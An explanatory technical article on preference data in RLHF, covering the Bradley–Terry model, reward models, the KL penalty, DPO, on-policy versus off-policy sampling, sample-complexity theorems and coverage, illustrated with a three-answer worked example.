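# On-policy and off-policy preference data in RLHF: do pairs sampled from one reference model suffice?

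## How preference pairs are collected and used in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then uses many thousands of these choices to make the model produce more of what people pick. The method suits tasks such as summarizing or giving advice, where people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write a rule for one. It became widely known through ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes it as now one part of a longer post-training process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

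Developers can take both responses in a preference pair from the model they start with, from the model as it changes during training, or from other sources, such as people or other models. The choice matters because the trained model's own responses may differ greatly from the ones people compared.

### From demonstrations to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, written $\pi$. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. The model generates text by sampling from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

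Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on demonstrations (prompts paired with good responses). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3. Developers then freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model to serve as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy starts out identical to the reference model.

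Next, people label preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that records which of them a person preferred. The distribution that the responses come from is the sampler. The labels are noisy: the labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT had passed a screening test, and they still agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Most projects handle the noise with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns preference into a probability:

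$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r^*_1}}{e^{r^*_1} + e^{r^*_2}} = \sigma\big(r^*_1 - r^*_2\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person who sees the prompt $x$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $r^*_1$ and $r^*_2$ are short for $r^*(x,y_1)$ and $r^*(x,y_2)$. The true reward $r^*$ is an unknown score that the model assumes to lie behind people's choices, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal reward, each is equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 2 gives the better response an 88 percent chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can't be used to determine how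 good a response is in absolute terms.

Developers then fit a reward model, a network $r_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$ that estimates the true reward. They usually build it from the fine-tuned language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. Fitting means minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big]$$

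Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The response that won the comparison is $y_w$, with the score $r_w = r_\phi(x,y_w)$, and the one that lost is $y_l$, with the score $r_l = r_\phi(x,y_l)$. The loss shrinks as the network scores winners further above losers. Responses outside $\mathcal{D}$ do not enter the formula, so the scores the trained network gives them are extrapolations.

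In the last stage, developers train the policy to earn high scores while a penalty holds it near the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. A larger weight $\beta$ penalizes this divergence more heavily. Like most early teams, Ouyang and colleagues optimized the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

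The reward model's loss averages over responses from the sampler, but the objective averages over responses from the policy, which changes during training. This difference is one reason for the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted it to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. They also used it to preserve variety and, in their story-writing tasks, to keep the text coherent, because they had asked labelers to judge only style.

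The objective has an exact solution if one allows $\pi$ to be any distribution whatever:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The sum $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy $\pi_r$ is the optimum because the objective for a single prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$.

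The ideal policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. It cannot produce a response that the reference model gives zero probability, but it can make a very rare one common. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set $\beta$ to 0.05 for their final policies. At that value, if one response scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Actual training only approximates the formula. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues' policy was still well short of the optimum after two million sampled continuations, though longer training largely closed the gap.

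### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same solution to remove a stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves. The derivation takes the logarithm of the solution and solves for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

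Now insert this into the Bradley–Terry formula. That formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends on nothing but the prompt, so it cancels. This is fortunate, because nobody can compute a sum over all possible responses. What remains expresses the chance of each label through the policy and the reference model alone. Replacing $\pi_r$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, and fitting it to the labels just as one fits a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

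$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

The quantity $s_i$, computed for both the winner ($i = w$) and the loser ($i = l$), serves as the reward. Training raises $s_w$ relative to $s_l$, with the largest adjustments on pairs where the current policy gives $s_l > s_w$. Basic DPO draws no new responses during training, so it learns about preferences only from responses generated by the sampler used to build $\mathcal{D}$.

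### The textbook recipe

The DPO paper's recipe for building $\mathcal{D}$ is to draw $y_1$ and $y_2$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every prompt and have people label them. These are reference-model pairs, meaning that both responses come from the reference model. Later theoretical work, such as *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), defines preference data in the same way. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) loosen the definition slightly by requiring only that both responses come from one source policy, for example a supervised fine-tuned model, which need not be the model that anchors the KL penalty.

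The recipe appeals to theorists because a single distribution both generates the data and anchors the penalty, so the distance between the trained policy and the reference model is also the policy's distance from its data. The recipe is a less reliable description of what developers do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same three stages but notes that production systems rarely run them as a single pass, because teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

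Rafailov and colleagues followed their own recipe in only one of three experiments, a controlled test in which a sentiment classifier labelled film-review text from their fine-tuned model. For dialogue, they used a public dataset of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown language model. Because they had no access to that model, they fine-tuned another one on the preferred responses and used it as the reference model, to reduce the mismatch between the data and the reference. For summarization, they reused the labels that Stiennon and colleagues had collected.

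### What the early projects sampled

Among the founding projects, one of the two procedures that Ziegler and colleagues tried in 2019 is the closest match to the textbook. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles and Reddit posts. Labelers saw four outputs for each prompt, all sampled from the initial model, and chose the best one. This takes less time than labeling separate pairs because the labeler reads the prompt only once, and the loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to a choice among four. The team sampled at a reduced temperature, which favours likely words, and applied the same temperature to the reference model in the penalty, so the sampler and reference model matched exactly. Later work often ignores this detail. The other procedure, which kept collecting labels on the policy's outputs as the policy changed, gave better summaries but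 made little difference for style.

The team noticed that sampling every output from one model made ranking harder, because outputs of a single policy tend to resemble one another. When choosing among four outputs, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on Reddit summaries.

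Ouyang and colleagues also stayed fairly close to the recipe. Their labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together in training solved the problem. Most of the responses came from multiple supervised fine-tuned models, and some came from policies already trained with PPO. The paper does not break the mixture down further, so readers cannot tell how many pairs came entirely from the final reference model.

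The comparisons collected for the 2020 summarization project were very different from the textbook setup. Stiennon and colleagues trained a succession of reward models and policies, training each new reward model on all the labels they had gathered so far. They had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and wrote that "we chose what seemed best at the time." Their published label counts for the final reward models total about 64,700 comparisons. In 44 percent of them, one of the two summaries was a human-written one from the original dataset. Another 27 percent compared two samples from the same supervised model, mostly an early one that the project later replaced. About 13 percent compared two samples from the same PPO-trained policy. Many of the rest involved best-of-$N$ samples, for which the team drew up to 512 summaries from a supervised model and kept the one that an earlier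 reward model scored highest.

Only 1,051 comparisons, or 1.6 percent, were reference-model pairs for the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The list contains none for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Rafailov and colleagues described this dataset as judgments on samples from a different but similarly trained fine-tuned model, which considerably understates its variety. Results on these labels are therefore weak evidence either way about how well reference-model pairs work.

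The 2017 project by Christiano and colleagues, which the language-model work built on, used no reference model. The team trained agents, starting from random behaviour, to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared video clips, one or two seconds long, of the agent's behaviour during training. To choose which pairs to show them, the team trained three reward predictors on different resamplings of the labels, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and selected those on which the predictions differed most. This was a rough way to find the most informative pairs, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

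The clearer result was that performance was poor when the team collected every label at the start of training. In Pong, some agents trained this way avoided losing points but never tried to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward predictor had captured only part of the true reward, and the agents optimized that part. An agent that starts from random behaviour changes far more during training than a fine-tuned language model does, so the failure does not carry over directly to RLHF on text.

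### What "on-policy" means

Researchers disagree about whether reference-model pairs count as on-policy. Under the strict definition, on-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy, and all other data are off-policy. Reference-model pairs are then on-policy only at the start of training, while the policy and the reference model are identical. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) use this definition in their survey, *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, and classify data from the initial model as off-policy for every later training step.

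Other papers define "on-policy" more loosely. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), on-policy data can also come from a recent checkpoint, and all the data in the experiments is generated before DPO training begins. By that definition, pairs sampled from the reference model count as on-policy throughout training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trains in rounds. Each round draws two answers per prompt from the current policy, labels them with an automatic ranking model, and uses the checkpoint from the start of the round as the reference model. Its "on-policy" pairs therefore come from the reference model and are resampled each round. The paper also samples at a lowered temperature and only from the most likely candidates for each next word, so the dataset excludes unlikely responses that the policy could produce.

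A separate distinction is when the data is collected. Online methods sample and label new responses during training, while offline methods use a fixed dataset. Gao and colleagues point out that neither distinction is tied to a particular algorithm. DPO usually runs offline, for example, but it can also run online if a human or automated labeler is available to label new responses. The two distinctions combine as follows, with "on-policy" used in its strict sense.

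| | Offline (fixed dataset) | Online (new labels during training) |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | Reference-model pairs, at the first update only | Fresh pairs from the current policy |
| **Off-policy** | Reference-model pairs after the first update; pairs from other models or people | New labels on another model's responses, a rare arrangement |

In practice the boundary is a matter of degree. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes an online setting in which the current policy generates a new dataset after every $T$ training steps, replacing the old one. With $T = 1$ the data are always on-policy. With $T$ as long as the whole run, this is the standard procedure. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) uses the term "batched on-policy" for methods in the middle of this range, which collect a large dataset, train on it for a while and then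 collect again. Stiennon and colleagues worked in much the same way but called their setting offline, so a reader who relies on the labels alone will misclassify one of the founding projects.

The strict sense is more useful because it distinguishes the responses that people compared from the responses that the policy now writes. The two can differ greatly. Stiennon and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 18 between their final 1.3-billion-parameter policy and its reference model, on summaries of fewer than about 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). An average log-ratio of 18 means that the policy typically gives its own summaries $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, times the probability that the reference model gives them. Some of that gap is only wording, since the reference model may fairly often produce a summary that says nearly the same thing. Even so, a sample of a few thousand pairs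 from the reference model would almost never include the exact texts that the trained policy is likely to write. Are comparisons between reference-model responses enough to train a policy that will no longer resemble the reference model?

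## What pairs from one reference model can teach

There is a good case that pairs sampled from one reference model are enough, though each argument for it holds only under certain conditions. The KL penalty limits how far training can move the policy from the reference model, and with unlimited labels the choice of sampler would often make no difference. Two responses from the same model also make for a fair comparison, and several theorems show that a learner can do well with very simple sampling. A small example makes the conditions easier to see.

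### Three possible answers

Suppose that the reference model can answer some prompt in only three ways. It gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.9, a good one with probability 0.0999 and a bad one with probability 0.0001. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −3. Developers draw 1,000 reference-model pairs and ask people to label them. On average the pairs divide like this:

| Pair | Expected number in 1,000 | Chance that the better answer wins |
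|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary answers | 810 | no better answer |
| Ordinary and good | 180 | 73% |
| Two good answers | 10 | no better answer |
| Ordinary and bad | 0.18 | 95% |
| Good and bad | 0.02 | 98% |

Out of a thousand pairs, an average of 0.2 pairs contain the bad answer. The thousand pairs contain 2,000 draws, so the chance that people never see it is $0.9999^{2000}$, or about 82 percent. Developers would need about 15,000 pairs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. Nobody collects that many labels on a single prompt, but the three answers can stand for three kinds of response that a reward model identifies across prompts.

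These data are enough to show which of the two common answers is better, since the good answer should win about 131 of its 180 comparisons with the ordinary one. The ideal policy then gives the good answer 23 percent of the time if β is 1, 45 percent if β is 0.5 and 99.96 percent if β is 0.1. A policy can therefore behave very differently from the reference model, as it does when β is 0.1, and still give responses that people have compared, because the good answer appeared in 190 of the 1,000 pairs.

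### How far the penalty lets the policy go

The penalty also gives some protection against errors in the learned reward on responses that people have not compared. The reference model has zero penalty, so the policy that maximizes the penalized objective cannot have a penalty larger than its gain in learned reward over the reference model. If the learned scores for a prompt span a range of $B$ points, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model on that prompt is therefore at most $B/\beta$.

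A second bound applies to each response separately. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove it for rewards between 0 and 1, and for a general range it reads

$$e^{-B/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{B/\beta}.$$

The formula for the optimal policy bounds the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's, because both $e^{r/\beta}$ and its average $Z(x)$ lie between the same two extremes. This holds even if the learned reward is wrong.

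In the example, $B$ is 4. If the reward model made the worst mistake this range allows and scored the bad answer four points above the other two, the trained policy would give the bad answer only about 0.5 percent of the time with β at 1, 23 percent of the time with β at 0.5, and almost always with β at 0.25. So the penalty is a safeguard when β is large compared with the spread of the scores, but it weakens quickly as β shrinks. At the value of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, it provides very little protection.

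### When the sampler makes no difference

The second argument assumes unlimited labels. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) consider one prompt with a finite list of responses, a policy that can give each response any probability, and a sampler that draws the two responses in a pair independently. They prove that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, DPO has the same optimum under every sampler that gives every response a nonzero probability.

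The DPO loss is a weighted sum with one term for each pair, and the sampler determines only the weights. Each term is smallest when the policy's implied preference probability equals the true one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single set of rewards matches the true probabilities for every pair, so all the terms reach their minimum together and the optimum does not depend on the weights. The argument also applies to a separate reward model, which minimizes the same kind of loss. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that the optimum depends on the sampler if preferences do not fit the model.

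In the three-answer example, then, a sampler that draws the bad answer once in 10,000 tries would eventually lead to the same policy as one that draws it every third time. Reference-model pairs therefore introduce no bias of their own, and developers who use them do not need to reweight anything.

The result also assumes a model flexible enough to fit every reward at once. A network that can't do this will fit frequent pairs at the expense of rare ones. The larger problem is that the result only holds eventually.

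### How much one label tells

How fast a finite set of labels approaches the ideal depends on how often each pair comes up and on how much each label reveals. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in true reward between two responses and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ the chance that the first one wins. A label is then a coin toss with variance $p(1-p)$. As it happens, $p(1-p)$ is also the rate at which $p$ changes with $\Delta$. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity, divides the square of that rate by the variance:

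$$I(\Delta) = \frac{(dp/d\Delta)^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p).$$

A comparison between two responses of equal reward has an information value of 0.25, the highest possible. The value falls to 0.197 for a reward gap of 1 and to 0.045 for a gap of 3, so measuring a gap of 3 to a given precision takes more than five times as many labels as measuring a gap near zero. Large gaps are hard to tell apart because people almost always choose the better response, 95 percent of the time at a gap of 3 and 98 percent at a gap of 4.

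The same quantity appears when Chen and colleagues calculate the curvature of the DPO loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the policy's implied rewards move away from the optimum. Each pair of responses contributes its sampling frequency multiplied by $p(1-p)$, so the loss can be flat because a pair is rarely sampled, because one response is almost always preferred to the other, or both.

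In the example, the 180 comparisons between ordinary and good answers supply about 35 units of information. That gives a standard error of about 0.17 on a true gap of 1, which is good enough for most purposes. The comparisons between ordinary and bad answers supply only 0.008 units, so developers would need more than four million reference-model pairs to estimate the bad answer's score as precisely as the good one's. Nearly all of this difference arises because the bad answer appears about a thousandth as often as the good one. Each label comparing it with an ordinary answer also gives about a quarter as much information.

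Developers do not always need a precise estimate, however. To learn only that the bad answer is worse, they need just a handful of labels, because each comparison with an ordinary answer comes out the right way 95 percent of the time. But the sampler does not produce even that many of these comparisons.

In practice, the two answers in each of the 810 ordinary pairs differ in wording and detail, and the reward model learns from people's choices which of those details matter. If the answers really were the same, there would be no gap to measure and the labels would be wasted. Reference-model pairs are good for learning small differences between common responses, because most of the labels go to such pairs. These pairs also have the highest value of $p(1-p)$, so each label gives the most information about the size of the gap.

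### Comparing like with like

The third argument is that when people compare two responses from a single model, their label depends mainly on the responses' content. Suppose a response's reward is the sum of two parts, one for content and one for style. Responses from a single model usually have much the same tone, formatting and level of ability, so most of the style part cancels in the difference between their rewards.

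When the responses in a pair come from two different models, a reward model can learn to tell the models apart instead of judging quality. If the stronger model also tends to use headings, the reward model can predict most of the labels from the headings. A policy trained on that reward would learn to write headings, whether or not its answers improved. Pairs from one reference model prevent this because both responses come from the same model. The reward model can still learn other shortcuts, since samples from one model vary in length and in other superficial ways that may sway people.

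The drawback of this cancellation is that people can't express a preference about something all the responses share. If a model begins every answer with an apology, comparing its answers won't show that people find this tiresome.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how serious the problem can be when people disagree about values. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses written to express different values, and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' English responses nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When the team drew four responses from one model, as developers commonly do when collecting preferences, only 15 percent of the sets contained a response that emphasized religion or tradition,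 on average across the models, and only 30 percent contained one that emphasized economic and physical security. Sampling at a higher temperature varied the wording but did not reliably add variety in values. The percentages are approximate because the automatic judge that classified the responses agreed with the team's own labels 80 to 91 percent of the time, but judging errors are far too small to explain the shortage.

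The team raised the two figures to 60 and 53 percent without a second model, by asking one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values. The models could evidently write the missing responses but seldom did so by default. For four alignment methods, including DPO, training on such sets then taught all four kinds of value better than training on responses sampled separately from 21 models. Such an instruction changes the sampler, so the results are not strictly reference-model pairs, even if the reference model wrote every word. They still have the benefit of coming from a single model, but the sampling no longer keeps returning its most typical answer.

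### What the theorems on simple sampling prove

The last part of the case comes from learning theory, which treats RLHF as a contextual bandit problem in which the learner receives a prompt, chooses a response, and gets feedback. In ordinary bandit problems, a learner that trusts its current estimates can get stuck on a poor choice. Algorithms that collect their own data therefore add a bonus for trying uncertain responses, while algorithms that learn from fixed data use pessimism, lowering the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. Wu and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty the learner needs neither. Their greedy method fits a reward model to the labels and uses the optimal policy for that model, without adjusting the reward estimates.

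The version for fixed datasets is the one that bears most directly on reference-model pairs. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the true reward is one of $N$ candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value of the penalized objective if the number of pairs $m$ satisfies

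$$m \;\ge\; \frac{6}{\beta}\, e^{\,2/\beta + 1}\; \frac{C \log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The coefficient $C$ compares the reference model with the distributions that generated the two responses, and it equals 1 when both responses come from the reference model. The paper's definition refers to the "empirical distributions" of the dataset, but the proof uses the distributions from which the responses were drawn. On this reading, the theorem proves that pairs sampled from the reference model suffice.

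With the penalty, halving $\varepsilon$ takes only twice as much data. Without the penalty, it generally takes four times as much. The penalized objective is smoothly curved around its optimum, so a small error in the learned reward lowers the policy's performance on that objective by an amount proportional to the square of the error. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels.

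The dependence on β is discouraging. The proof has to convert errors on the trained policy's responses into errors on the responses in the data, and each conversion can introduce a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The table shows the effect for 1,000 candidate rewards, 95 percent confidence, an error of 0.01 and $C = 1$. It also shows the most that training could gain over the reference model, which is the smaller of 1 and $1/(8\beta)$ by Hoeffding's lemma.

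| β | Largest factor by which a response's probability can grow | Largest possible gain over the reference model | Pairs that guarantee an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.125 | 120,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.25 | 1.8 million |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.625 | 1.8 billion |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 1 | 78 trillion |

These guarantees are for the worst case, and actual needs may be far lower. Still, the theorem's guarantees are strongest when there is little to gain from training. At β = 1, a developer who did no training would already be within 0.125 of the optimum.

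Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A simple case suggests that the greedy method can't avoid it altogether. Suppose the reference model gives a response probability $e^{-1/\beta}$, and the learner wrongly scores that response one point above everything else. The resulting policy produces that response about half the time. The learner can't detect the mistake until the response appears in the data, which takes roughly $e^{1/\beta}$ draws. The three-answer example has the same structure, with the bad answer as the rare response.

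Wu and colleagues' online method instead draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model in every round. The paper shows that the method's regret, the total shortfall from the optimal policy over all rounds, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In a simulation with six possible responses, this greedy method did nearly as well as methods with an exploration bonus, but β was set to 1, which favours the greedy method.

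Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, studied other values of β and improved the online guarantee by removing its dependence on the eluder dimension, a measure of how much step-by-step exploration a class of reward functions may require. Their bound on regret after $T$ rounds is of order $(1/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta}\log T\,\log(NT/\delta)$. For methods with an exploration bonus, the corresponding bound grows only in proportion to $1/\beta$ but depends on the eluder dimension. Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and explicit exploration when it is weak. They found the same pattern in a small simulation with three responses, direct scores in place of comparisons, and values of β from 2 down to 0.0005. The randomness of the reference model kept the greedy learner sampling every response when the penalty was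 strong, but the learner tended to settle on inferior responses when it was weak.

An earlier paper in this line is easy to mistake for a defence of reference-model pairs. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to show that the penalty makes the faster rate possible. Their algorithm has two stages. It first collects $m$ labelled reference-model pairs and trains an intermediate policy on them. Then it draws both responses of $n$ new pairs from that intermediate policy, and fits the final reward model to everything. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the numbers required are

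$$m \sim \frac{D^2 e^{B}}{\beta^2}, \qquad n \sim \frac{e^{B}}{\beta\,\varepsilon}.$$

Here rewards lie between 0 and $B$, and $D^2$ measures how large the reward model's error on any one response can be, relative to its average error on the reference model's responses. The factor $e^B$ reflects how little we learn from lopsided labels. When the rewards of two responses differ by a large $B$, $p(1-p)$ is close to $e^{-B}$.

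Both numbers grow as β shrinks, but only as powers of $1/\beta$, which is much slower than $e^{2/\beta}$. The reference-model pairs only need to make the reward model roughly right everywhere, and their number does not depend on the final accuracy $\varepsilon$, which the fresh pairs supply. In a simulation by Zhao, Ye and colleagues with five possible responses, an even mixture of the two kinds came much closer to the optimal policy than the same total number of reference-model pairs. Reference-model pairs alone were less efficient even though the reference model chose among the five responses uniformly, so that none was rare.

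They also prove that when β is below 1/4 and $\varepsilon$ is small, there are problems on which every algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to the smaller of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$. The greedy theorem's dependence on $\varepsilon$ is therefore about as good as it can be, and any improvement would have to come from how its other factors depend on β.

Pessimism is one way to get that improvement using only the reference model's responses. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pessimistic learner reaches the fast rate as long as the data cover the optimal policy's responses, no matter how poorly they cover the rest. The main results are for direct scores, and the paper extends the approach to comparisons. As β shrinks toward zero, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$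 grows without bound, but in the three-answer example the optimal policy never gives any answer more than about ten times as often as the reference model does, because the reference model already gives the good answer almost 10 percent of the time.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, derived nearly exact error rates for learning from direct scores on the reference model's responses. Let $S$ be the number of prompts, $A$ the number of possible responses, and $C^*$ the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. With $n$ scores, a pessimistic learner's error is of order $SAC^*/(\beta n)$ under a strong KL penalty and $\sqrt{SAC^*/n}$ under a weak one, where it no longer depends directly on $\beta$. No method can do substantially better in the worst case.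 According to the paper, the greedy approach avoids pessimism but has an exponentially worse dependence on $1/\beta$.

These results are the best theoretical support for relying on the reference model alone, but they require good responses to be reasonably common already and the learner to discount its scores for responses it has hardly seen. Plain reward modelling and DPO do no such discounting. It is also not obvious that the first condition holds for language models, given the factor of 66 million for the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' policy. If a reward model had to learn about each text separately, a ratio of that size would make reference-model pairs useless. The pairs can work only to the extent that what the reward model learns from labels on the reference model's texts generalises to the texts that the trained policy will write.

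## Coverage: where the learned scores can be trusted

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out pairs from the same sampler that produced its training data. The average error on these pairs can be tiny even if the model's score is badly wrong for a response that the sampler rarely produces. Training the policy may then make that response common. Coverage measures this risk by comparing the probabilities that the policy and the sampler give to the same responses.

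### How a small error becomes a large one

In the three-answer example, the reference model gives the ordinary, good and bad answers with probabilities 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −3. Suppose the reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the bad answer a 3, which is six points too high. The mean squared error over the reference model's responses is 0.0001 × 36 = 0.0036, so the root-mean-square error is only 0.06 points. A test on a thousand new reference-model pairs would probably not reveal the error.

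But when β is 0.25, the optimal policy for these scores gives the bad answer 72 percent of the time. The mean squared error over this policy's responses is 26, about 7,200 times as large. These responses have an average learned score of 2.4 but an average true reward of −1.9.

The factor of 7,200 is the ratio of the bad answer's two probabilities, 0.72 and 0.0001. The same reasoning works for any policy $\pi$ and sampler $\mu$. For a fixed prompt, let $e(y)$ be the error in the learned score of response $y$, and let $C$ be the largest value of $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. Then

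$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e(y)^2\big] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y)^2 \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e(y)^2\big].$$

So moving from the sampler to the policy multiplies the mean squared error by at most $C$. The factor is exactly $C$ when all the error falls on the response with the largest ratio, as in the example. If the policy can produce a response that the sampler never does, $C$ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

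### Why comparisons have to cover pairs

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states its bound in terms of differences in reward rather than the error on a single response, because comparisons reveal only those differences.

Let $J$ be the KL-penalized objective with the true reward, $\pi^*$ the policy that maximizes it, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximizes the same objective with the learned scores $\hat r$. By definition, $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the learned scores. Combining this fact with the true shortfall cancels the KL penalties and leaves

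$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\;y_2\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\big(r^*(y_1)-r^*(y_2)\big)-\big(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\big)\Big].$$

The right side is the average error in the reward difference between a response from the ideal policy and one from the trained policy. Labels tell us about this error only on the sampler's pairs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error in reward differences over reference-model pairs, and suppose that neither policy gives any response more than $C$ times its reference probability. A pair can then become at most $C^2$ times as likely, and taking the square root gives

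$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

This bound is loose. The two responses in a reference-model pair are independent draws, so $\varepsilon$ is twice the variance of the error on a single response. Bounding the error separately for $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ then gives $\sqrt{2C\varepsilon}$, which is smaller than $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ whenever $C$ is above 2. In the example, $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 610, $\sqrt{2C\varepsilon}$ is 10 and the actual shortfall is 4.0. Because $\varepsilon$ falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, a policy with twice the $C$ needs twice as many labels for the same guarantee under the tighter bound, but four times as many under the looser one.

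When both responses in a pair are drawn independently from one model, a model that covers single responses also covers pairs. Datasets assembled from several sources can lack this property. For example, if people compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones, both kinds may be common in the data, but the labels contain no information about whether long answers are better than short ones.

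### Global, local and single-policy coverage

Theorists distinguish kinds of coverage by the set of policies for which the ratio must stay below $C$. The table gives the smallest possible $C$ for the three-answer example, with the reference model as the sampler.

| Kind of coverage | Policies that must satisfy the limit | Smallest $C$ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Every policy | 10,000 |
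| Local | Every policy within a chosen KL divergence of the reference model | About 1,550 for a divergence of 1 |
| Single-policy | One target, usually the ideal policy | 8.6 with β at 0.25 |

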